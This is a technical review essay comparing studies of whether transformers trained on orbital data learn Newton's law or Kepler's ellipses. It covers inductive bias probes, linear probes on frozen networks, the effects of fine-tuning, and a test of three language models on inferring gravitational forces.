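The nearest thing to a control is a symbolic regression that Internò and colleagues ran on forces from a linear probe. These forces were off by about 25 percent on average but had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, far better than the fine-tuned network's. PySR nevertheless ranked three formulas as follows, from lowest to best:

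$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+1.16}, \qquad \sin(\sin(\sin(0.07\,r)+0.48)), \qquad \frac{0.1}{r^2}+\sin(\ldots)$$

The first formula increases with distance, as does the second factor in the galaxy 1 formula. The third contains the inverse square plus a sine term, which the researchers treat as noise. None contains the product $m_1 m_2$. If the researchers scaled the forces within each sequence, as in the arrow experiment, that would explain the missing masses but not the leftover sines. It seems PySR can produce odd formulas even from fairly good forces, so a formula's oddness is a poor guide to how bad the predictions are. Internò and colleagues reprint the 2025 paper's galaxy 1 formula for the fine-tuned network, so their comparison does not add a sixth law.

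### A few strong forces dominate the training

The forces in the second experiment span more than nine orders of magnitude. The planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000 and the star masses by a factor of 10. Distances range from 0.3 to 50 AU, which adds a factor of about 28,000 because the force falls with the square of the distance. Together, these factors make the strongest force almost three billion times the weakest.

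Fine-tuning on the squared error handles such a range badly. Suppose the force on one planet is 1,000 units and the force on another is 1 unit. A prediction that is 1 percent too high for the first planet is off by 10 units, which adds 100 to the total squared error. A prediction of zero for the second planet adds only 1. A small improvement on the strong force therefore reduces the total more than predicting the weak force exactly.

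For circular orbits, the published distributions imply that about 96 percent of the sum of all squared forces comes from planets closer than 1 AU to their star and heavier than $10^{-4}$ solar masses. These make up 0.4 percent of all planets, or about 38 of the 9,000 training systems. Predictions for the other systems could be wrong by large factors without much effect on the fine-tuning loss. Selecting the version with the lowest held-out error has the same weakness. The search for a formula has it in a milder form, since PySR used absolute errors instead of squared ones.

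Multiplying all the forces by the same number would not change these proportions, and it is unclear whether Vafa and colleagues did so. The only unscaled forces they print, in the test on language models, are around 0.00003, whereas most of the recovered formulas give values between 0.5 and 1. So either they enlarged the forces for this experiment or they left out a constant factor when they printed the formulas. Training on the logarithm of the force would have helped, because equal percentage errors would then count equally for strong and weak forces, but they do not mention doing this.

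A network fine-tuned in this way could fail the second experiment even if it had a good internal estimate of the acceleration. The arrow experiment doesn't have this problem, because the largest force in each of its sequences is 1.

### The oracle's advantages

For each test point, the oracle looks up the two training points with the closest true states and averages their forces, without using a network.

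In the second experiment, the oracle has an advantage beyond knowing the state. A plain distance between two states adds up the squared differences in mass, position and velocity. The masses of any two planets differ by at most 0.001 solar masses, which adds no more to the distance than a shift of 0.001 AU. By this measure, a planet like Jupiter and one 10,000 times lighter at the same place have almost the same state, though the forces on them differ by a factor of 10,000. An oracle that averaged the two forces would be badly wrong for the lighter planet.

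The oracle still recovered the law, and there are two likely explanations. The team may have rescaled the state so that the planet's mass counts for more, though their description does not mention this. Or the nearest training points may usually have been on the same orbit as the test point, and so had the right masses. The two labelled moments from each test system make this possible, and the restriction to the 5,000 test moments closest to the training data makes it more likely. If a planet has moved from 20 to 20.5 AU since the labelled moment, the force on it has changed by only 5 percent, so copying the old value is nearly right.

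Under the second explanation, the oracle mostly copied forces and did not have to extrapolate a law. The copied forces follow Newton's law because the true ones do, so symbolic regression recovers it. The oracle still shows that the labels contain enough information to recover the law when the state is known and every label can be looked up exactly. A network has to store the labels in its parameters, and 10,000 steps of training on other systems can make what it stored less accurate. A fairer comparison would be a second network of the same size, fine-tuned on the same labels but with the true masses, positions and velocities as its input.

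### Whether the planet's hidden mass explains the failure

The network failed in the arrow experiment even though the scaling removes the planet's mass from the target. The most obvious explanation for its failures, that the mass can't be inferred from the path, therefore can't be the whole explanation. It has some merit for the second experiment, where a network can learn the mass from the two labelled moments only by memorising them.

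The version with two bodies of similar mass, where a long record of positions determines both masses, answers it too. Vafa and colleagues trained that network for 10 passes through its data and again applied symbolic regression to the force magnitudes it predicted after fine-tuning. The result was

$$F \propto \frac{m_1}{e^{r}}$$

In this formula, the force at least grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance. Between 1 and 3 AU, the force falls by a factor of 7.4, close to the correct factor of 9. Between 10 and 30 AU, it falls by a factor of nearly 500 million, while the correct factor is still 9. The formula therefore resembles Newton's law only for bodies that are close together, whose strong forces dominate the errors. It may describe what the network learned about close pairs but not about the rest.

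The missing second mass is harder to justify. Both masses come from the same distribution here, so the numbering of the bodies is arbitrary, and any correct law must be symmetric in the two masses. The network had the information needed to learn this, though the signal was weak at weekly intervals. The paper reports only one formula for this version, so it is unclear whether a different sample of points would have produced the same one.

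Together, the experiments rule out the hidden mass as the whole explanation. The version with similar masses still has the problem of the few strong forces, but the arrow experiment has neither problem, so it is better evidence. Its remaining peculiarity is the small number of labels, which was deliberate because the purpose was to test how the network extrapolates from little data.

### The same task for language models

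In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force task to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models were trained on a great deal of text about physics, including Newton's law, but not on the simulated orbits. The team could not fine-tune them because the companies do not release the parameters, so they put the labelled examples in the prompt.

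The experiment used five random systems with 450 observations each. The prompt described the model as a physics expert and explained that the coordinates were those of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin. For each system, it gave the true force magnitude as the "outcome" of 10 observations and listed the other 440 outcomes as unknown, without mentioning that the outcomes were forces. The model could reason at any length before filling in the missing values.

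The task is fairly easy for someone who thinks of gravity. In the paper's example prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) AU has an outcome of $2.9077 \times 10^{-5}$, and three steps later, at (−26.04, −7.08) AU, it has an outcome of $2.9093 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance gives 0.02118 and 0.02119, which agree to within 0.05 percent, about as well as the rounded coordinates allow. Dividing this constant by the squared distance at any other moment gives the missing outcome without using any mass.

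Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on the 2,250 values from each model gave

| Model | Recovered formula for the force |
|---|---|
| o3 | $F \propto m_1$ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $F \propto \dfrac{1}{m_2 - 0.50}$ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $F \propto m_1$ |

These formulas are simpler than those for the fine-tuned network, but the team cautions that this may be due to the smaller number of systems. There are only five planets and five stars, so each mass takes one of five values. In the example, the planet's distance changes from 27.0 to 25.6 AU over the whole sequence, which changes the force by 11 percent, while the forces in different systems can differ by factors of thousands. A model that only repeated a typical labelled value for each system would get most of the variation in force right, and a search would attribute that variation to whichever mass best matched the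 five levels. The formula $F \propto m_1$ is a correct part of Newton's law, which suggests that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the general level of the force in each system roughly right but missed how it changes along the orbit.

The formula for Claude Sonnet 4 is stranger because it makes the force infinite for a star of 0.5 solar masses, the lightest in the distribution. But with five stars, a search can use such an expression to single out one system with an unusually high value.

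This test is only partly comparable to the main experiments, because a language model may fail it even if it knows Newton's law, by not realising that the unnamed outcomes are forces. A prompt that identified them as forces would have distinguished this failure from not knowing the law. No one seems to have published a rerun on later language models. These models have improved quickly since 2025, so the results may not describe current ones.

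## Inductive bias as a test, and whether fine-tuning distorts it

Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which replaces force with many randomly chosen quantities that also follow from a planet's state. It measures whether a fine-tuned network extrapolates these quantities according to the state. Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the network. They read the force from the unchanged network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

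### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner knows the outputs for two of five orbits, and every output is 0 or 1. There are eight ways to fill in the other three. If all eight are equally likely, any guess gets one and a half of the three right on average. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this, showing that no learning algorithm predicts unseen outputs better than any other when performance is averaged over every function that could have produced the data.

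An algorithm can therefore do well only on some functions, at the expense of the rest, and its inductive bias determines which. A world model also singles out some functions. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that belongs to the input $x$, the world model allows only outputs of the form

$$y = g(\phi(x))$$

so two inputs with the same state must have the same output, and a network that has learned the world model should extrapolate accordingly. Vafa and colleagues test the whole learning procedure, which takes a small dataset, fine-tunes the network on it and returns a prediction function. They define "foundation model" as this procedure, so the term covers more than the pre-trained network.

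### Two scores for a finite number of states

The probe is easiest to follow with only a few states and outputs of 0 or 1. The experimenters flip a coin for each state to choose its output. They draw a small set of examples, fine-tune a copy of the network on them and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with new coin flips and a fresh copy, for 100 runs in all. They then count how often the predictions for pairs of inputs agree, rather than measuring accuracy, because a state missing from the examples has no single right answer.

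The first score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects the state. It is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the prediction function after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The second score, D-IB, measures whether the network distinguishes states. It is the probability that two inputs with different states get different predictions:

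$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

As an example, take a marker that starts at position 1 on a line and makes two moves. The state is its final position.

| Moves | Final position | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| right, left | 1 | left |
| stay, stay | 1 | stay |
| right, stay | 2 | stay |
| stay, right | 2 | right |

A learner that goes by the final position always gives the first two sequences the same output, and likewise the last two. A learner that goes by the last move treats the second and third sequences as the same, although they end in different places. If each position or last move gets its output from a coin flip, the scores are:

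| How the learner extrapolates | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By final position | 1 | 0.5 |
| By last move | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Same output for everything | 1 | 0 |

Even the learner that goes by position gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because two coin flips match half the time. The last row shows why the probe needs both scores, since a learner that ignores its input still respects every state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues rescale the published scores so that 1 is perfect on both. One sentence in their appendix gives the perfect score as 0, which contradicts their tables.

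### The version for orbits

The state of an orbit varies continuously, so two orbits almost never share one exactly. Vafa and colleagues replace agreement with a graded measure, extrapolative predictability:

$$\hat I(x, x') = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x)),\, \hat m_D(x')\big)\Big]$$

The function $h$ converts the prediction for one input into a guess at the prediction for the other, $\ell$ is the error of that guess, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over the datasets. In the orbital experiment, $h$ leaves the prediction unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared difference. Suppose three fine-tuned copies predict 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for one orbit and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for another. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the predictability is −0.02. The predictability should be close to zero for orbits in similar states and far below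 zero for orbits in very different states.

An oracle sets the standard for how far apart the predictions should be. It fits a function of the true state to each dataset, and the same formula applied to its predictions gives $I^*$. The experimenters then group pairs of orbits by $I^*$ and average the network's values within each group:

$$\text{IB}(\underline{s}, \overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat I(x, x') \;\big|\; \underline{s} \le I^*(x, x') \le \overline{s}\big]$$

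If the network extrapolates like the oracle, a plot of the network's values against the oracle's follows the 45-degree line. In practice, the team plotted plain distances between predictions. They took 2,000 inputs, sorted pairs of them into 20 bins by the distance between the oracle's two predictions, and averaged the distances between the network's predictions in each bin.

The orbit test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Each example is a point from a different sequence, and its output is a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe the state. The weights were chosen from 50 random sets by keeping the one whose outputs best preserved the order of the distances between states. A separate copy of the network was fine-tuned on each dataset. The oracle was either a linear fit or a small network with two hidden layers of five units, and both gave similar results.

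The plotted points lie far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned networks made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. The paper shows this result in a plot but doesn't quantify the gap.

The team then made the test easier. They used the network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose positions determine both masses. They also labelled two moments of every sequence and had the network extrapolate only along those sequences, so it could learn quantities that stay constant, such as the masses. The points still clustered away from the line.

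How strongly this failure counts against Newtonian computation depends on the units of the state. The paper does not mention rescaling the state's six numbers. If they are in astronomical units, years and solar masses, positions vary far more than velocities and masses, and the published distributions imply that the two position coordinates account for about 98 percent of the variation in a typical output. The task would then be close to computing a sum such as $2x - y$ from coordinates in the network's input. Failing at that is a serious defect, but it has little to do with gravitation. The bins might be the cause, because a network can extend such a sum to new bins only if it has learned their order.

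If the team did rescale the six numbers to equal spread, the planet's mass would matter as much as each of the others. In the main experiment, that mass can't be inferred from the positions, so even a program that applied Newton's laws perfectly would fall short of the line. The easier version removes this problem, so failure there is more informative.

Comparing distances has its own weakness. A network whose outputs were all half the correct values would also miss the 45-degree line, even though it ordered the states correctly. But a constant factor can't explain why similar states got different predictions, so it is not the whole explanation.

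### Othello, the lattice and new tasks

Vafa and colleagues applied the two finite-state scores to five types of network on two simpler problems. In the lattice problem, described above, a marker moves along a line of two to five positions. In the board game Othello, the input lists the moves so far and the state is the board. The pre-trained networks almost always predicted a legal move. But on the longest line, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, and in Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62. The networks tended to group states that have the same legal next moves. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.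 Pre-training rewards this because predicting a legal move requires only the set of legal moves, not the full board.

The paper also claims that the scores indicate how well a network learns useful new tasks. The team fine-tuned ten Othello networks, five with pre-training and five without, on three tasks, such as predicting which colour has more tiles. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but leave out the sign. Correlations recalculated from the published scores are almost the same size but all negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to learn the new tasks less well. One network without pre-training has an extreme ratio of about 23, but the correlations stay negative when that network is excluded.

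Pre-training can help a model a great deal even when the model scores poorly on the probe. The transformer answered the question about colours correctly 96 percent of the time with pre-training and 75 percent without it, although pre-training lowered its ratio on the probe from 4.5 to 1.9.

### The case against linear probes

Vafa and colleagues prefer this indirect method because a linear probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. A probe's result also depends on how the experimenter represents the state. In Othello, earlier researchers got different results when they labelled each square by colour than when they labelled it relative to the player whose turn it was, although both labellings contain the same information. R-IB and D-IB avoid this problem because they depend only on whether two inputs have the same state.

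The orbital version lacks that advantage. Its outputs are linear functions of six particular numbers, which differ from linear functions of the ellipse's size, eccentricity and orientation. A network that organised its predictions around ellipses might do badly on the functions in the test but well on linear functions of the ellipse's properties. Vafa and colleagues did not test this alternative.

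### Reading physics from a frozen network

Internò and colleagues avoid fine-tuning. Their method, PhyIP, fits a linear probe to the activations $h_t$ at one layer of the unchanged network, to predict a physical quantity $s$ at the next moment:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = W h_t + b$$

The probe uses the same weights $W$ and $b$ at every time step. Separate weights for each step could let the probe itself track the rotating direction of the force. The team tests the probe on systems whose parameters lie outside the training range, then runs symbolic regression on its output.

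They support the method with a bound on the probe's error:

$$\text{probe error} \;\le\; C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K^2\,\text{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the network's own prediction error, $K$ measures how far the quantity is from being a linear function of the physical state $x$, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. If the network predicts well and the quantity is nearly linear, the probe must succeed. Internò and colleagues also conclude that the probe fails if the network predicts badly, but that doesn't follow from an upper limit on the error. The derivation also assumes a network that adds a computed displacement to the current state. The 2025 transformer assigns probabilities to bins, so the bound doesn't directly cover it.

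The team applied the method to orbits and to three simulations of gas in and around stars. For the gas, they probed networks trained to predict its next state and tried to recover its total internal energy. The table gives the average percentage error on the unfamiliar test systems.

| System | Linear fit to raw input | Linear probe on frozen network | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent gas layer | 58.5 | 36.9 | 41.2 |
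| Envelope of a red supergiant | 88.2 | 18.2 | 21.1 |
| Supernova | 142.1 | 140.4 | 18.3 |
| Orbits (force) | 65.2 | 24.5 | 81.5 |

The supernova is Internò and colleagues' best evidence that fine-tuning can exaggerate what a network has already learned. All the networks predicted the explosion badly, and the linear probe found no usable information about energy in them, yet fine-tuning brought the error down to 18.3 percent. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught the network the task rather than measuring what it already contained. This is plausible, because the input includes the gas's density and temperature, and a network can learn to calculate energy from these without being able to predict the explosion. However, the fine-tuned result varied greatly, with an uncertainty of ±18.5.

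In the turbulent layer, the symbolic regression gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so this law requires only a multiplication and a sum over space, and the linear fit to the raw input should have found it too. The fit probably failed because it had a separate weight for each of roughly 65,000 inputs, whereas the probe on the network used the same weights at every point and summed the results. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the network contributed.

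Full fine-tuning did much worse than the frozen probe only on the orbits. In the two gas systems that the networks predicted best, it did only slightly worse. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't inherently destroy what a network has learned about physics, and something specific to the orbital experiment must help explain the large gap there.

### How strong the orbital evidence is

The orbital probe's forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's. The probe was applied to the tenth of the transformer's twelve blocks. The team chose this block because it scored best on the 50 test sets, so the 0.91 is somewhat too high. A small nonlinear probe did about as well, with a correlation of 0.88.

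A high correlation is easier to get than it seems. The forces were probably scaled to a magnitude of about 1, since otherwise they would also depend on the planet's hidden mass and could not be predicted to within 25 percent. If so, for circular orbits of the sizes in the 2025 data, reversing the sign of the planet's position gives a correlation of about 0.87 with the force. It is unclear why the published fit to the raw input reached only 0.45.

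The percentage error is better evidence. A fixed multiple of the position would get the magnitude of the force wrong by about 42 percent on average, while the probe's error was 24.5 percent. The activations therefore seem to contain more than the position, perhaps the direction of the star independent of its distance. But the probe did poorly on some planets in the solar system, which would be odd if it were reading out a universal law. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, whose orbit is almost a perfect circle, and its error for Uranus was about 70 percent.

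The two methods also used different training examples. According to the published settings, the team trained the orbital probe on 10,000 trajectories. The fine-tuned network learned from a copy of the 2025 arrow data, which has only a few labelled points per planet. The frozen probe may have performed better because its examples were far more varied. Fitting it to the same few points would show whether this was the reason, but Internò and colleagues do not report such a test.

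They report a control that casts doubt on their explanation. Last-layer fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.65, well below the frozen probe's 0.91. In the method they cite, this kind of fine-tuning retrains only the output layer. If they followed that method, the earlier layers were not changed, so this part of the decline must have another cause, such as the choice of layer or the examples.

### Whether changed weights mean erased physics

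Internò and colleagues claim that fine-tuning overwrote physics that the frozen network held. Their appendix gives the relative change in the parameters of each block:

$$\delta^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \theta'^{(l)} - \theta^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert \theta^{(l)} \rVert}$$

where $\theta^{(l)}$ are the parameters of block $l$ before fine-tuning and $\theta'^{(l)}$ those after it. The change was below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10. Activations in the early blocks stayed almost the same. In the strongly changed blocks, their similarity to the original activations fell below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

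The team then looked at the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most, and found the neuron that best correlated with each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but did not fall for mass. They conclude that the optimiser discarded the changing quantities and kept the constant ones.

A fall of 0.15 in one neuron is a weakening and does not show that the network lost the information. Distance may still be readable from a weighted sum of many neurons, which is the criterion Internò and colleagues use for the frozen network. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned network's activations would test this directly, but they report no such probe. The low similarity is also inconclusive. The similarity measure depends mostly on the strongest patterns in the activations, so a strong new signal can lower it while the old quantities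 stay readable. The reversed force on Jupiter is evidence against complete erasure, because the fine-tuned network must still have tracked where the planet was.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest caution. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning small networks in controlled settings rarely altered their underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made a capability appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the network again on a task that needed the hidden capability, the capability returned after a few training steps. One could run the same check on orbits by retraining the fine-tuned network on varied forces and comparing how quickly it learns with how quickly a network without pre-training does.

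It is also unclear how closely the replication matches the original. The transformers and training sets are the same size, but Internò and colleagues list settings for a two-body task, while most of the 2025 systems have several planets. They do not report their network's error in predicting positions or say whether it used bins. They fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, which is five times the 0.0002 that Vafa and colleagues selected and twice the highest rate that Vafa and colleagues tried. A higher rate tends to move the parameters further, so the changes Internò and colleagues report may be larger than those in the 2025 network.

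Internò and colleagues blame the failure on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass. This might explain the poor predictions of force vectors, but it can't explain the failure on force magnitudes, for which Vafa and colleagues used stars of many different masses. The replication also left out the 100 small datasets and the comparison with the oracle, so it did not retest the inductive bias probe.

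### When fine-tuning reuses what a network has learned

Even when fine-tuning doesn't erase good features, it can leave the model using them poorly. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning begins with a new output layer, usually with random weights, and that layer's early errors cause the layers below to adapt to those weights. The features for inputs like the training examples change together with the output layer and end up matching it, but very different inputs keep their old features, which the output layer no longer fits.

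"Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves that fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe on data that differ greatly from the fine-tuning data, provided the original features were good. In the paper's experiments, fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network reduced the problem. Neither group reports trying this on orbits.

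*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a network reuses features from pretraining. The analysis uses diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Each input feature is multiplied by two weights, whose product, $\beta$, is the feature's effect on the output. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning examples, training selects the one with the smallest penalty, and the penalty can depend on what the network learned in pretraining.

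In the case with the strongest dependence on pre-training, the penalty approaches

$$\sum_d \frac{\beta_{\text{new},d}^2}{|\beta_{\text{old},d}|}$$

so a feature that was strong in pre-training is cheap to use again. Suppose two features had strengths of 1 and 0.01, and both equal 1 in the only labelled example, whose output is also 1. Training then gives the first feature an effect of 0.99 and the second 0.01. If the penalty ignored pre-training and simply added up the squared effects, each would get 0.5. For a new input that has only the first feature, the two networks would predict 0.99 and 0.5, although both fit the example perfectly.

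The starting weights determine which penalty applies. Very large starting weights, in pre-training or in the new output layer, make fine-tuning ignore the old features altogether. Other settings make it prefer solutions with few features, which helps if the new task needs only a few. The theory also includes a trade-off between relying on old features and preferring few of them. Anguita and colleagues express it with two quantities: $\text{PD}$, which runs from −1 for full dependence on pre-training to 0 for none, and $\ell$, which runs from 1 for a strong preference for few features to 2 for none. For all starting weights,

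$$1 \le \ell + \text{PD} \le 2$$

so a network that depends fully on its old features has no preference for using few of them. An intermediate setting has some of both. It works best when the new task needs a subset of the features from pre-training.

The team checked the theory on an image network trained on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on two others. As predicted, smaller starting weights for the output layer improved the results, at least for medium-sized training sets. The team also fine-tuned small transformers on multiplication with remainders, and found that fine-tuning was harder when the new problems involved prime factors that had not occurred before. They did not study orbits, their networks were much more complicated than the solvable ones, and they did not control how many features the old and new image tasks shared.

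Under this theory, both groups could be right about orbits. A network trained on positions might contain the force as a weak feature, because predicting the next bin depends mainly on other things. A linear probe trained on thousands of labelled trajectories can still find and amplify a weak feature. Fine-tuning on a handful of points would rely on the stronger features, which fit those points just as well but extrapolate badly. The failure could also come from the starting weights of the new output layer, which neither group reports varying.

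### Availability and use

A successful linear probe on a frozen network shows that someone with enough labelled examples can calculate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activations. The evidence of Internò and colleagues suggests that an approximation to the scaled force can be calculated this way from their transformer, but it doesn't establish that the transformer uses the force to predict positions. Liu and colleagues fit linear probes for both the force and the parameters of the ellipse, and report that the context length determines which of the two a network learns to compute.

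Fine-tuning a network on a few examples tests whether the network, trained with a particular recipe, uses a quantity when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues define inductive bias in this way, so the objection that fine-tuning changes the network does not refute their result. But changing the learning rate or output layer changes the learning procedure, and may change its inductive bias. Their result therefore holds for the recipes they tried, and does not show that the frozen network lacks a representation of the force.

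A small experiment would connect the two findings: fit a linear probe to the frozen 2025 network, using the same few labelled points per planet that Vafa and colleagues used for fine-tuning. If the predicted force vectors pointed at the Sun, the fine-tuning method would be at fault. If they did not, the force could be recovered only by someone who already knew it for many other orbits.

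## Keplerian and Newtonian computation in the same kind of network

Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers to find out why the 2025 network failed on forces. They replaced the bins with plain coordinates, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions the network could use. According to their linear probes, a network that uses 100 positions encodes the ellipse, while one that uses only the last two encodes the force.

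### One star and a hundred positions

Every sequence in their main dataset follows one planet around the same star at the origin. The star's gravitational parameter $GM$, the product of the gravitational constant and the star's mass, equals 1, so a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves at speed 1 and takes about 6.3 units of time to go round. The semi-major axis is distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and the eccentricity between 0 and 0.8, and the ellipse can point in any direction.

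Each sequence starts at perihelion and contains 100 positions, 0.2 units of time apart. A program computes them by solving Newton's equation of motion numerically. The largest orbits take 17.8 units of time, so every planet completes at least one revolution, and planets on the smallest orbits complete nearly nine.

| | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.5 to 5 solar masses | always $GM = 1$ |
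| Planets per system | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| Average eccentricity | about 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Time step | a week or six months | always 0.2 |
| Coordinates | 7,000 bins per axis | continuous numbers, or bins for comparison |

### Coordinates instead of bins, and noise against drift

With continuous coordinates, the network receives $x$ and $y$ as numbers and outputs the next $x$ and $y$. It trains on the squared error, so the task is regression rather than classification into bins. Nearby positions are similar inputs from the start, while the 2025 network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly.

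Vafa and colleagues got better results with bins, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way errors build up. They gave a regression network the first 50 positions of an orbit and had it generate the other 50, using each prediction as input for the next. The first errors were small, but they grew so quickly that the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this growth because rounding removes small errors and no prediction can leave the grid.

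Their remedy, which comes from work on image generation, is to train the network on slightly wrong inputs. The training minimises

$$\sum_i \big\lVert \mathbf{r}_{i+1} - f(\mathbf{r}_i + \sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i, \ldots, \mathbf{r}_0 + \sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_0) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the network, each $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ is a random shift, and $\sigma$ sets its typical size along each axis. Only the inputs contain noise. The target $\mathbf{r}_{i+1}$ is exact, so the network learns to find its way back from small errors like the ones it will later make itself. The generated orbits were most accurate at $\sigma = 0.1$, which is half the distance that a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 covers in one step. Weaker noise did not stop the drift, and stronger noise drowned out the orbit.

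The team then compared regression networks at their best noise level with classification networks at their best number of bins, measuring the average distance between the generated and true positions over 50 steps. Regression was more accurate for every size of training set. Without noise, however, it could be less accurate than classification on large training sets, which would explain why bins worked better in 2025.

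The paper describes noisy inputs only for the regression networks, although a network that uses binned coordinates could also train on them. Some of regression's advantage may therefore come from the noise rather than the continuous coordinates.

Liu and colleagues claim in the abstract of their paper's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version that learning any world model requires smooth coordinates. A network with binned coordinates and a context of two positions would test this claim, but their February 2026 preprint does not report one.

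### What changes with the context length

With these two changes, the networks predicted well but still did not encode the force precisely. The team then shortened the context. With a context length of 2, the network receives only the planet's current and previous positions.

To find out what each network had learned, the team fitted linear probes to activations throughout the network and kept the best score for each quantity. The Newtonian quantities were the magnitude of the force and its $x$ and $y$ components. The Keplerian ones were the semi-major axis $a$, the semi-minor axis $b$ (half the ellipse's shortest diameter) and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. For a planet with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ in the plane of its orbit, this vector is

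$$A_x = v_y L - \frac{GM\,x}{r}, \qquad A_y = -v_x L - \frac{GM\,y}{r}, \qquad L = x v_y - y v_x$$

The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector points from the star towards perihelion, and when $GM = 1$ its length equals the eccentricity. Under an inverse-square force, the vector stays constant throughout the orbit. For example, a planet with $a = 1$ and $e = 0.5$ passes perihelion at $x = 0.5$ with a speed of 1.732, so $L = 0.866$ and $A_x = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. At aphelion, the planet is at $x = -1.5$ and moves in the opposite direction at 0.577, so $A_x = -0.5 + 1 = 0.5$.

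The approximate $R^2$ values were:

| Quantities | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between the two lengths, the scores changed steadily in opposite directions. (One caption in the preprint's appendix gives the trend the wrong way round, but the text and the other results agree.)

For the force, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 3 percent of the standard deviation of the true values with two positions and about 32 percent with 100. The true values vary widely because the force is 1 at distance 1 but 100 at perihelion on the smallest and most elongated orbit. For orbits distributed evenly over the published ranges, each component of the force has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The typical error is therefore about 0.05 with two positions. With 100 positions it is over 0.5, more than half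 the force at distance 1.

Internò and colleagues probed their full-context transformer for forces and found a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83. Both groups therefore found a rough version of the force in networks with a long context. Internò and colleagues count this as evidence that the network learned the physics, whereas Liu and colleagues count a similar score as a failure to learn Newton's model.

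Networks with longer contexts also made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Kepler's method being more robust to noise, but the larger number of positions alone may explain it. If a network extrapolates from the last two positions and the current one is off by 0.001, then, ignoring gravity, the next prediction is off by 0.002 and the fiftieth by about 0.05. If the network instead uses 100 positions, an error in one of them matters little, and this would also be true of a Newtonian network.

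### What the ellipse readings cover

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu concludes that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's laws. The evidence is indirect, because Liu's team looked for ellipses in its own networks, which were trained on one star and continuous coordinates. In the network of Vafa and colleagues, the team examined only the embeddings, not the activations where an encoded ellipse would be. Vafa and colleagues describe their network as a collection of piecemeal heuristics, and nobody seems to have checked whether an ellipse is among them.

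The high scores for the ellipse may also be partly due to where the sequences start. Each one starts at perihelion, so its first position gives the direction of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. A network with a context of 100 can use that position throughout the sequence, but the position soon falls outside a context of 2. Starting the sequences at random points of the orbit would remove this advantage.

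Predicting the planet's position requires knowing both the ellipse and when the planet reaches each point on it, which Kepler's second law describes. The published probes test for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's direction from the star, but not for the fraction of the period that has passed since perihelion. They therefore give better evidence of Kepler's first law in the network than of his second.

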